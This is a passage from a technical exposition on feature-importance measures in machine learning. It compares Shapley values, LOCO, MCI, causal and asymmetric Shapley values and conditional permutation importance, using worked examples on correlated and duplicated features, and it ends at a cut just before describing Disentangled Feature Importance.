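Conditional importance under squared error satisfies the minimal axiom in standard regression models, where the noise is independent of the features, but it can fail to in other models. Suppose one feature determines the mean of the outcome and a second, independent feature determines only the outcome's spread. Removing the second feature doesn't change the best prediction, so its conditional importance is zero even though the outcome depends on it.

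No score can satisfy both the minimal axiom and efficiency for two identical columns, because the minimal axiom requires each column to score zero, while efficiency requires the two scores to sum to the explained variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing repeated features beforehand or keeping one representative of each group. Their assumption still allows near-copies. For example, two thermometers with small independent errors each provide a little information that the other lacks, so the minimal axiom requires both to score above zero, but it does not determine by how much.

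Other researchers regard sharing as an advantage, and Verdinelli and Wasserman quote two examples. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient Nonparametric Statistical Inference on Population Feature Importance Using Shapley Values*, point out that earlier measures give two collinear features zero importance even when each is predictive alone, whereas the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Iooss and Prieur, in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, recommend the Shapley value because it divides the joint contribution of a group of inputs among the individual inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that it does this but doubt that it solves the problem.

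The defence of equal sharing is convincing for a pair of identical features if the aim is to avoid overlooking something predictive. An analyst can see from two scores of ½ that the columns carry useful information, but would miss this if both scores were zero. The defence is weaker when there are many copies, since each of a hundred identical columns gets only 1 percent of the credit and could easily be mistaken for noise. The Shapley value is also still sensitive to correlation, even though it shares credit. In two of Verdinelli and Wasserman's four simulations, it moved in the opposite direction to LOCO as the correlation between features rose.

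An investigator may also want a proxy to receive credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods, which discriminates by race even if the lender never records race. A score that credits features for the information they share can help an investigator find such a proxy, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which feature to change.

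An analyst who knows that one column is the original and another a copy can give up symmetry instead of efficiency. An asymmetric Shapley value averages only over orderings that respect a chosen order of precedence. If the original must enter first, it gets all the credit and the copy gets none, and the scores still sum to the explained variance. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes such a score for data with very many features. However, the result depends on the chosen order, and the data in two identical columns cannot justify one order over the other.

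### Taking the largest contribution

Catav and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two different uses of importance scores. An engineer wants to know which features a particular model relies on. A scientist fits a model in order to study something else, such as a disease, and would consider two genes equally important if they carry the same information about it. For the scientist, they propose to score a feature by its largest contribution to any set:

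$$I_j = \max_{S} \big[ V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S) \big].$$

They call this score Marginal Contribution Feature Importance, or MCI, and show that it is the only score that meets three axioms. A feature's score must be at least its conditional importance. Removing other features from the table must never raise the score. The score must also be the smallest that meets the first two conditions.

The formula follows from the axioms. If we eliminate every feature except $j$ and the members of any set $S$, the conditional importance of $j$ in the smaller table is its contribution to $S$. By the first axiom, its score there is at least that large, and by the second, its score in the full table is no lower. This holds for every $S$, so the full-table score is at least $j$'s largest contribution, and the third axiom makes the two equal.

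Duplicating a feature doesn't change MCI. A set with two copies of a column is worth as much as a set with one, so an extra copy adds no new contribution values except zero, and every feature's maximum stays the same. In the three-coin example, the first coin gets 0.75 bits and the others get 0.25 each, however many copies of the first coin the table contains.

MCI gives up efficiency so that scores don't depend on the number of copies. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, each feature contributes most when it enters first, so the scores are 1, 2 and 3. They sum to 6, although the features together explain only 3 units of variance. In general, the scores of any group sum to at least what the group explains, so they can't be read as shares.

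MCI also gives proxies high scores. In the pair with a correlation of 0.9, $X_1$ gets 1 and the proxy gets 0.81, twice its Shapley value. MCI is never lower than the Shapley value, stand-alone importance or conditional importance, since none of these can exceed the feature's largest contribution. Each of two identical columns gets 1, and so does each coin in the exclusive-or example. An analyst therefore can't tell from MCI whether a feature is redundant or indispensable, and the Shapley value has the same limitation.

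The second axiom is the most debatable of the three. Catav and colleagues defend it with the example of exclusive-or, where eliminating one feature should be able to lower the other's score but not raise it. The axiom also means that adding a feature can never lower another feature's score. If a researcher scores a proxy and later obtains the variable it stands in for, the proxy keeps its full score, even though the researcher now knows it is redundant. This suits a search for everything related to a disease, but not a search for the smallest set of measurements that predicts the disease.

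With MCI, the analyst can also report the set to which a feature adds the most. In the earlier example where $Y$ is $ZW$ plus noise, the proxy $Q$ for $Z$ adds the most to the set that contains only $W$, which shows that $Q$ is useful together with $W$ when $Z$ is absent.

### Do near-copies get nearly equal scores?

Exact copies get equal Shapley values by symmetry, and one would expect near-copies to get nearly equal ones. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, claim that this can fail for SHAP, the local version that divides a single prediction among the features. They consider a feature $x_j$ that approaches a copy of $x_i$:

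$$x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is independent noise with mean zero. According to their lemma, the SHAP values of the two features can stay apart even as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

The proof uses the model $f = x_i x_j$ and an interventional value function, which fills in absent features without regard to the values of the present ones. Here the fill-in values come from a fixed background sample, as in DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the two features' averages in the background. The difference between their SHAP values is

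$$\phi_i - \phi_j = x_i m_j - x_j m_i,$$

which approaches $x_i(m_j - m_i)$ as the two inputs become equal.

For example, suppose both features are 2 in the input, and in the background they are uncorrelated with averages $m_i = 1$ and $m_j = 0$. The average background prediction is 0 and the prediction for this input is 4. The SHAP values are 1 for $x_i$ and 3 for $x_j$, even though the two features have the same value. Feature $j$ gets more credit because it is further from its background average.

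The algebra is correct, but the gap appears only when the two averages differ, and features with different averages are not copies of each other in the background. If the background follows the same equation as the input, then $m_j = \alpha m_i$ and the gap disappears. The lemma therefore describes a mismatch between the input and the background, which could arise if someone collected the background sample before calibrating two sensors to agree. It does not contradict symmetry, because the two features have different values on their own under this value function.

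When the value function is explained variance, the Shapley values of the two correlated features differ by $1-\rho^2$, which goes to zero as the proxy approaches a perfect copy.

SHAP also split credit almost equally when Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one sensor channel in a dataset modelled on human activity recognition, giving the original 0.33 and the duplicate 0.31. But they require that an explanation stay the same when someone deletes a near-copy and lets the original take over its role in the model. Equal sharing violates this requirement even when the copies are perfect, because the original's score rises from ½ to 1.

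## Can a feature the model ignores receive credit?

Suppose a model's prediction is the value of feature $x_1$, and the data also contain a correlated feature, $x_2$, that the model never uses. Some Shapley attributions give $x_2$ almost half the credit for a prediction and others give it none, because they fill in absent features differently.

So far, $V$ has mostly measured how much variance the ideal predictor could explain across a population. Here the model $f$ is fixed, and the scores divide up a single prediction $f(x)$, as in SHAP. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the value function has to fill them in.

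### Two ways to fill in absent features

Let $S$ be the set of present features and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones. The observational value function averages the model's output over the absent features as they are distributed when the present ones have their given values:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The interventional value function draws the absent features from their overall distribution, whatever the present ones are:

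$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Both versions are easy to compute from a very large data table. The observational version averages the model's outputs over the rows that match the input on every feature in $S$. The interventional version keeps all the rows, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the input's values, and averages the model's outputs on the altered rows. It can therefore run the model on rows that no one would ever observe, while the observational version uses only real rows.

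Both sets of scores sum to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction, and they coincide when the features are independent.

Many papers call the observational scores "conditional Shapley values" and the interventional scores "marginal Shapley values". These names are confusing because "conditional" refers only to how the absent features get their values. The observational scores are still averages over all orderings, not conditional importances.

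Now let $f(x) = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and take the input $(1, 1)$.

| Features present | Observational value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ is present alone. Among rows with $x_2 = 1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.9, so the observational version predicts 0.9. The interventional version overwrites $x_2$ with 1 in every row, which has no effect on a model that doesn't read $x_2$, and the average stays at 0. The observational scores are

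$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.45,$$

and the interventional scores are 1 and 0. Under either version, $x_2$ adds nothing when it enters last.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the observational scores for any linear model with two standardised features. When $f(x) = x_1$, they are $x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}x_2$ and $\tfrac{\rho}{2}x_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. With $\rho = 0.9$, the prediction at the input $(1, -1)$ is 1 and the scores are 1.45 and −0.45, so a feature that the model ignores appears to have lowered the prediction. The interventional score in a linear model is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, whether or not the features are correlated.

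These local scores are related to the population scores for the same pair, 0.595 and 0.405. Multiplying each observational score for $x_2$ by the prediction and averaging over the population gives its population score, $\rho^2/2 = 0.405$. The credit a proxy gets from explained variance therefore has the same source as the credit an unused input gets from the observational version.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, but the observational version gave it some when they included it among the features to be scored, and the scores of the features the model uses shrank.

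### Models that agree on all real data

This example again uses two identical columns, now standard normal, and several models that make the same prediction on every real row. The table gives the two columns' scores for each model at the input $(1, 1)$.

| Model | Prediction | Interventional scores | Observational scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| $2x_2$ | 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
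| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $101x_1 - 99x_2$ | 2 | 101, −99 | 1, 1 |

The observational scores are the same for all four models, because the observational version only averages predictions on real rows, where the four models are the same function. These scores therefore can't show which column a model uses. An engineer might need to know which one it is, since a fault in the sensor behind column 1 would ruin the predictions of $2x_1$ but not those of $2x_2$. The interventional scores do differ between the models, but only because they include predictions on rows where the columns differ, and the data contain no such rows.

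Unlike LOCO, neither set of scores shows that one column could replace the other.

### The causal argument for the interventional version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the correct one for explaining a model. They rely on the distinction between observing a value and setting it, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses with the "do" operator. When a lender observes older applicants, their average outcome reflects both age and income, because older applicants tend to have higher incomes. Setting a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, and the variables correlated with it need not change.

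Janzing and colleagues then separate the true features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The two normally agree, but they don't have to. Entering a different age into a credit-scoring program changes neither the applicant's income nor the income entered. The other inputs therefore keep their overall distribution, and

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

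which is the interventional value function. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. It only requires that the inputs cause the program's output, which is true of any program.

Giving credit to an unused feature doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because that axiom applies to the value function, not to $f$. In the example above, $x_2$ adds 0.9 to the value of the empty set under the observational version, so it isn't a dummy in that game. As Chen and colleagues note, Sundararajan and Najmi have proposed a stricter axiom, which gives zero credit to any feature that never affects the model's output. Only the interventional version satisfies it.

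SHAP has used both versions. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the observational version, but to save computation they assumed independent features and computed the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one, and that attempts to approximate the observational version more closely made SHAP worse. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used implementations use the interventional version by default.

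Janzing and colleagues' paper reports experiments on linear models, using simulated normal data and sensor readings from smartphones. The interventional scores had smaller errors, but the researchers defined a feature's true score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two versions can differ but not which one is right, so the case for the interventional version depends on the causal argument.

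### Indirect influence and two difficulties

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* traces the disagreement to different views of indirect influence. A feature can be a proxy for one the model uses even if changing it alone never changes the model's output. Adler and colleagues hold that such a feature can still have influence, because the model's other inputs carry its information. On this view, an explanation of a lender's model should reveal redlining even if race is not an input. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output, and see it as an advantage of the interventional version that it gives such features no credit.

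The paper calls the choice a catch-22 because both versions have a serious difficulty. The observational version requires a model of how the features depend on each other. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets to condition on, and the fitted model contains little of the information needed, so analysts have to estimate the conditional distributions separately.

Even with perfect estimates, the observational scores depend on which features the analyst scores. Suppose we add a third column, identical to $x_2$ and also ignored by the model, to the example where $f(x) = x_1$. The feature $x_1$ now adds 1 if it enters first, with probability ⅓, and 0.1 otherwise, so its score falls from 0.55 to 0.4. The two ignored columns get 0.3 each. With more copies, the score of $x_1$ approaches 0.1, and the ignored columns together get almost 0.9 of the credit for a prediction that equals $x_1$. According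 to the paper, two fairness audits of the same function could therefore report different numbers, depending on whether they treat a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy as one feature or two.

The interventional version avoids this problem but runs the model on inputs that never occur. The paper's example is a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the other two. When the third is absent, the interventional version fills it in from other rows, so it almost never equals the product. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's output on them may have nothing to do with what it learned. Rozenfeld's example of an impossible input is a fifteen-year-old with a driver's licence.

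For the model $101x_1 - 99x_2$, the features receive scores of 101 and −99 even though the prediction is only 2. These scores correctly describe the formula, but they come entirely from behaviour that never affects a real case. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland defend the observational version because evaluating a model far from the data can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

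A common variant makes the problem worse by drawing each absent feature separately, which also removes the correlations among them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated this variant the clearest of those they compared, but a clear explanation may still be misleading.

Both versions are legitimate. The interventional version measures how the output changes when someone changes an input, and the observational version measures what we learn about the output from knowing a feature's value. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the choice should depend on the application, citing a credit study that favoured the interventional version and a gene study that favoured the observational one.

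### Asymmetric Shapley values

Neither version accounts for causal relationships among the features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) add causal knowledge by averaging only over orderings in which known causes enter before their direct and indirect effects. The resulting scores satisfy all four Shapley axioms except symmetry. Their paper, *Asymmetric Shapley values*, uses the observational value function. With the interventional one, the order would not matter in a linear model, because a feature's contribution is the same in every position.

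This solves the problem of added copies, since a copy known to be an effect of the original scores zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. But if column 1 is known to determine column 2, column 1 gets all the credit for each of the four models in the earlier table, including $2x_2$, which uses only column 2. An asymmetric Shapley value can therefore give all the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

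Frye and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to enter before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small symmetric Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and it gets credit for this information when it enters before them.

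An analyst can also reverse the order. In a simulated admissions process, the researchers required an applicant's choice of department to enter before gender, so that gender's score measured only what it adds once the department is known. The score was zero when gender affected admission only through the choice of department, but not when men also benefited from referrals missing from the data. Putting gender after the department makes the score resemble conditional importance, which is the purpose here.

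Asymmetric Shapley values can depend heavily on a very weak causal link. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, consider a model that computes the exclusive-or of two independent binary features. When the prediction is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If the user declares that $x_1$ causally precedes $x_2$, even with an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 for $x_1$ and ½ for $x_2$.

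### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orderings and change the value function instead. Like Janzing and colleagues, they use the expected output when someone sets the features in $S$, but they imagine changing the real features rather than only the model's inputs. Changing a real feature also changes whatever it causes. A feature can then affect the prediction directly, because the model uses it, or indirectly, by changing another feature that the model uses.

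They compare the methods on four causal structures that produce the same data, using a linear model that ignores one feature. The table applies their analysis to $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, with a correlation of 0.9. Each cell gives the score of $x_1$ and then the score of the ignored feature $x_2$.

| Why the features are correlated | Interventional | Observational | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
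| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| Each influences the other | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |

The causal Shapley value credits the ignored feature only when changing that feature in the world would change $x_1$, and all of that credit is for an indirect effect. The asymmetric version can't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, because neither determines which feature should enter first.

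Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On a day in October and a day in December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. The interventional scores for season and temperature were much the same on both days, with nearly all the credit going to temperature, even though 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season, which affects temperature, while the causal scores divided it between the two. The researchers consider the causal explanation the most natural, but they acknowledge that user studies would have to confirm this.

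Both methods require causal knowledge that the user may not be able to get from the data. For asymmetric Shapley values, a partial causal order is enough, such as knowing that age comes before education. Causal Shapley values also require the user to specify, for each group of features with no known order, whether a hidden cause or mutual influence makes them correlated. *shapr* (2025), a software package that implements both methods, takes this information as input. If the user puts all the features in one group, the causal scores equal the interventional scores when the user assumes a hidden cause, and the observational scores when the user assumes mutual influence.

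Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the benefit of their method, and recommend that an expert check them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal structure from the data instead. This can help in some cases, but not with two correlated normal features, because all four structures in the table fit the same data equally well.

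A related method can give zero credit to a feature that a good model needs. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the reading, but in this example breakfast size is unrelated to diabetes. With a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96 percent after 20 grams of carbohydrate and about 4 percent after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. An ordinary Shapley value therefore gives a large breakfast a negative score, which someone might misread as a sign that eating more protects against diabetes.

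Martin and Haufe treat the feature they are scoring as observed and the features already present as set by hand. Setting the glucose reading by hand removes its connection with breakfast and diabetes, so the carbohydrates get a score of zero. They still improve the score of glucose, because knowing the size of the breakfast makes the reading more informative. But the two scores no longer sum to the difference between the prediction and the average, so the method does not satisfy efficiency. It also requires a known causal graph.

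### A causal objection to the observational version

Rozenfeld uses asymmetric scores to argue against the observational version. For $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, the asymmetric scores are 1 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and 0.1 and 0.9 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Averaging the two cases gives 0.55 and 0.45, the observational Shapley values. Rozenfeld concludes that the observational version treats a correlation as causation in both directions, and he calls this version fundamentally flawed. He regards the interventional version's reliance on unrealistic inputs as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly.

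The calculation is correct, but it follows directly from the definition, since a Shapley value with two features is the average over two orderings. It is a good reason not to interpret 0.45 as the effect of $x_2$ on the model's output. The score can still be interpreted as information, because learning $x_2$ helps someone predict that output, whatever causes the correlation.

Rozenfeld's claim that the other problem is merely practical is hard to accept when the columns are identical. Collecting more data would never produce a row in which they differ, so $x_1 + x_2$ and $101x_1 - 99x_2$ would always fit equally well. A penalty on large coefficients would select $x_1 + x_2$, but the interventional scores of 1 and 1 would then depend on the analyst's choice of penalty.

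## When does conditional importance miss a feature that matters?

A feature's conditional importance is small whenever the remaining features can replace it, no matter how useful its information is. Two identical columns therefore each score zero, even when deleting both makes the prediction much worse.

Near-copies cause the same problem. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann simulated an outcome that is the sum of four features plus a little noise. The features had equal effects and a variance of 1. They were independent except for $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation Altmann raised from 0 to 0.99. At 0.99, dropping either $X_1$ or $X_2$ from a random forest hardly changed its error. In a support vector machine, both features scored about as low as a column of random numbers.

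In the population, the four features together explain a variance of 5.98. Dropping either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone loses only 0.02 of it, while dropping $X_3$, whose effect is no larger, loses 1. But dropping both $X_1$ and $X_2$ loses 3.98, two thirds of the total, so an analyst who deleted every feature with a score near zero would lose most of the predictive power.

*LUCID* (2026), which proposes a local importance score, likewise warns that temperature and season may each score low because they predict each other, even though the model depends on both.

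### Removing features one at a time or together

It is safer to delete one feature and then score the rest again. After the analyst deletes column 1 of the identical pair, the score of column 2 rises from 0 to 1, so column 2 has to stay. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, the features $X_1$ and $X_2$ also both score 0 at first, but $X_2$ still scores 0 after the analyst deletes $X_1$, so $X_2$ can be deleted too.

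*SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of feature selection methods, includes a procedure of this kind, based on 1996 work by Koller and Sahami. The procedure removes the feature whose absence hurts prediction least. To save computation, it compares each feature only with the features most strongly correlated with it, so it can miss cases where many weakly correlated features could together replace that feature.

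The order of deletion can matter. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$, and $Y$ is $X_3$ plus noise. All three features score zero, because any two of them determine the third. If $X_1$ is deleted first, $X_2$ can be deleted too, leaving only $X_3$, but if $X_3$ is deleted first, the predictor needs both $X_1$ and $X_2$. Rescoring after each deletion preserves the prediction, but it does not always find the smallest sufficient set.

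The alternative is to score several features as a group. The conditional importance of a group $G$ is the loss from removing all its members at once:

$$V(\text{all features}) - V(\text{all features outside } G).$$

A group's score equals the sum of the losses from removing its members one after another, in any order. In Altmann's example, the loss from removing $X_1$ is 0.02 and the loss from then removing $X_2$ is 3.96, so the pair scores 3.98. A group's score can be larger than the sum of its members' separate scores, as it is here, or smaller, as with the two exclusive-or coins, which score 1 each and 1 together.

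The R package *xplainfi* (2026) implements this and treats LOCO as the special case of a group with one member. It can also train a model on the group alone to estimate the group's stand-alone importance.

Groups that share features can also be redundant. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) tested a group score on 14 groups, three of which contained predictive features. Each pair of these three shared some of those features. The method consistently identified the three groups but could not rank them against each other. It scores a group using only the small models in an ensemble that contain none of the group's features, and because of the overlap, these were the same models for all three groups.

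### Finding the group

Analysts often don't know in advance which features belong together. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest growing a group around the feature of interest. The analyst first computes LOCO for that feature alone, then adds the feature most strongly correlated with it and computes LOCO for the pair. The analyst repeats this, each time adding the feature most strongly correlated with the current group, until the group contains every feature. Plotting LOCO against group size shows how the score grows.

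In Altmann's example, the curve for $X_1$ starts at 0.02, jumps to 3.98 when $X_2$ joins, and then rises by 1 for each of the other two features. The score can rise because the new feature substitutes for features already in the group or because it has an effect of its own. The new feature's own LOCO score helps distinguish the two. $X_2$ scores only 0.02 by itself but raises the group's score by 3.96, so it was a substitute. $X_3$ raises the group's score by 1, the same as its score by itself, so that rise reflects its own effect.

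Verdinelli and Wasserman demonstrate the procedure on ten features, three of which have pairwise correlations of 0.95. The outcome depends on the product of the squares of two of these three. LOCO understates the first feature's importance less as the group grows. They allow any measure of correlation, and the choice matters because a feature and its square can be uncorrelated in the ordinary sense.

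*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) also starts from a correlated group but gives each feature its own score. It removes the feature and everything correlated with it, adds the feature back, and records the gain in accuracy. Identical columns score 1 each. In the pair from earlier, where $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ is a proxy with correlation 0.9, the scores are 1 and 0.81, so the redundant proxy looks almost as important as the original. The method would miss a suppressor. The weight of someone's clothes has a conditional importance of ½ when the scale reading is present, but it adds nothing once the reading is removed.

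### Correcting LOCO for correlation

A linear model shows exactly how correlation lowers a LOCO score. Let the ideal predictor be $\mu(X) = \sum_k \beta_k X_k$, and let $\nu_j = \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}]$ be the best guess of feature $j$ from the others. Without $X_j$, the best predictor is the same formula with $\nu_j$ in its place. The two predictions differ by

$$\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X) = \beta_j (X_j - \nu_j),$$

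and LOCO is the mean square of this difference:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \beta_j^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \nu_j)^2\big].$$

The second factor is the variance of $X_j$ that the other features don't explain. A low score can therefore mean that the coefficient is small or that the other features predict $X_j$ well. A feature with a coefficient of 10 and an unexplained variance of 0.01 scores 1, the same as an independent feature with a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1.

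Verdinelli and Wasserman propose dividing LOCO by the second factor. In a linear model this normalised LOCO equals $\beta_j^2$, so the correlated pair scores 1 and 0 at any correlation below 1. With identical columns, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the score is undefined, although the paper's table lists it as $\beta^2$ when only one column has an effect. Normalised scores also depend on the feature's units. Recording height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies the score by 10,000, so analysts should standardise features before comparing their scores.

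In nonlinear models, normalising doesn't remove the whole effect of correlation. Decorrelated LOCO, which the same researchers introduced in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, is the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others. Write $W$ for the feature of interest and $Z$ for all the rest. The calculation keeps the relationship between features and outcome, $\mu(w,z)$, but draws $W$ and $Z$ separately:

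$$\text{decorrelated LOCO} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} \iint \big(\mu(w,z) - \mu_0(z)\big)^2 p(w)\,p(z)\,dw\,dz,$$

where $\mu_0(z)$ is the average of $\mu(w,z)$ over the overall distribution of $W$. In practice, the analyst takes the value of $W$ from one row and the other features from another, and runs the fitted model on the combination. In a linear model, the result is again $\beta^2$.

### Predictions where there are no data

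Many of these combinations almost never occur in real data. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, their values differ by more than 2 in fewer than one real row in 100,000, but in about 16 percent of rows that pair the features at random. The score then depends on the fitted model's predictions in regions with little or no training data, which is also a problem for the interventional value function.

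When two features are perfectly correlated, the data don't determine their decorrelated LOCO. With two identical columns, the score of column 1 is 4 for the model $2x_1$, 0 for $2x_2$, 1 for $x_1 + x_2$ and 10,201 for $101x_1 - 99x_2$, although all four models make the same prediction on every real row. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard an infinitely wide confidence interval as the appropriate result in this case.

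The difficulty begins well before the correlation is perfect. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* reports simulations with 10,000 observations and 100 repetitions on four models. With random forests, the confidence intervals for decorrelated LOCO contained the true value in 75, 0, 21 and 5 percent of the repetitions. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, which was to discard features whose correlation with $W$ exceeded 0.5 and then compute ordinary LOCO. In two of the four models, the resulting intervals never contained the true value with any of the three estimation methods. The researchers got the best results overall by assuming a partly linear model with interactions. With random forests, those intervals contained the true value in 30, 91, 85 and 100 percent of the repetitions.

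### How the scores respond to rising correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman later compared LOCO, normalised LOCO, decorrelated LOCO and the Shapley value on four simulated models with 1,000 observations each. They averaged the estimates over 100 repetitions and plotted them against the correlation $\rho$ between features. The table gives the population scores of $W$ derived from the models' formulas, first for $\rho = 0$ and then for $\rho = 0.8$. $Z_1$ to $Z_4$ are other features, and every outcome also includes noise.

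| Outcome | LOCO | Normalised LOCO | Decorrelated LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5W$, with $Z_1$ a proxy for $W$ | 25 → 9 | 25 → 25 | 25 → 25 | 25 → 17 |
| $5\cos W + 5\cos Z_1$ | 5.0 → 3.0 | 5.0 → 8.5 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 8.1 |
| $1.5\,WZ_1$ if $Z_2 > 0$, otherwise $Z_3Z_4$ | 1.13 → 0.41 | 1.13 → 1.13 | 1.13 → 1.13 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| $5W$, with $Z_1 = 3W^2 + \text{noise}$ | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

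In the second and third models, the Shapley value rises with $\rho$ while LOCO falls, and the estimates in the paper also moved in opposite directions. As $\rho$ increases in the cosine model, the two cosines tend to be high or low together, so the variance they jointly explain grows from 10.0 to 16.2. The Shapley value gives each feature half of this total, so it rises too. LOCO falls because each feature becomes easier to replace with the other.

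Decorrelated LOCO is constant in the population, and its estimates were the least affected by correlation, but they were far too low in the fourth model. None of the population scores is distorted there, because $Z_1$ reveals the size of $W$ but not its sign, so it can't replace $W$ as a predictor of $5W$. The estimates were too low because decorrelated LOCO needs predictions for combinations of $W$ and $Z_1$ that are missing from the data. For example, it needs predictions for $W = 2$ and $Z_1$ near 0, but $Z_1$ is close to 12 when $W$ is 2.

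Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO for general use, as the simplest and most reliable choice. They report that it did better than the Shapley value most of the time. In the table, it does better in the first and third models, but in the cosine model it is inflated slightly more than the Shapley value.

Estimates of conditional importance also depend on the learning algorithm. In a linear test with 21 correlated features, ordinary random forests underestimated normalised LOCO, and the error grew with the correlation. The researchers therefore fitted a linear regression first in their four simulations, then trained a forest on its residuals.

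### Conditional permutation importance

Refitting a model for every feature is slow, so some methods alter the feature's values instead. Ordinary permutation importance, the shuffling test described earlier, breaks a column's correlation with the other features, so the model must predict on unrealistic rows. In Altmann's random forests, this made the two correlated features appear more important than the two independent ones, with average ranks of about 1.5 and 3.5, although all four had the same effect. LOCO tended to rank the independent features higher.

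Conditional permutation importance preserves the correlation between $X_j$ and the other features. As *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it, the method keeps the fitted model and replaces the value of $X_j$ in each row with one that fits the other features in that row. The replacement keeps only the information about $X_j$ that the other features contain.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that under squared error this method and LOCO have the same target. Once the other features are fixed, the original prediction and the altered one are independent draws from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so the error rises by twice the average variance of $\mu(X)$ given $X_{-j}$. Du and colleagues halve the increase, which gives

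$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

and this is also the population value of LOCO. In the pair with a correlation of 0.9, replacing $X_1$ raises the error by 0.38, half of which is the familiar 0.19. With identical columns, the replacement always equals the original and the score is zero.

Conditional permutation therefore misses a feature that has a substitute, just as LOCO does, and its estimate can be worse. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), errors in the fitted model affect conditional permutation in proportion to their size, while LOCO's error depends on their square, which is much smaller when the model is accurate.

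### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du and colleagues accept that conditional importance suits the task of choosing features, where shared information really is redundant. For explaining which measurements carry the predictive signal, they propose a different score, Disentangled Feature Importance. It has three steps:

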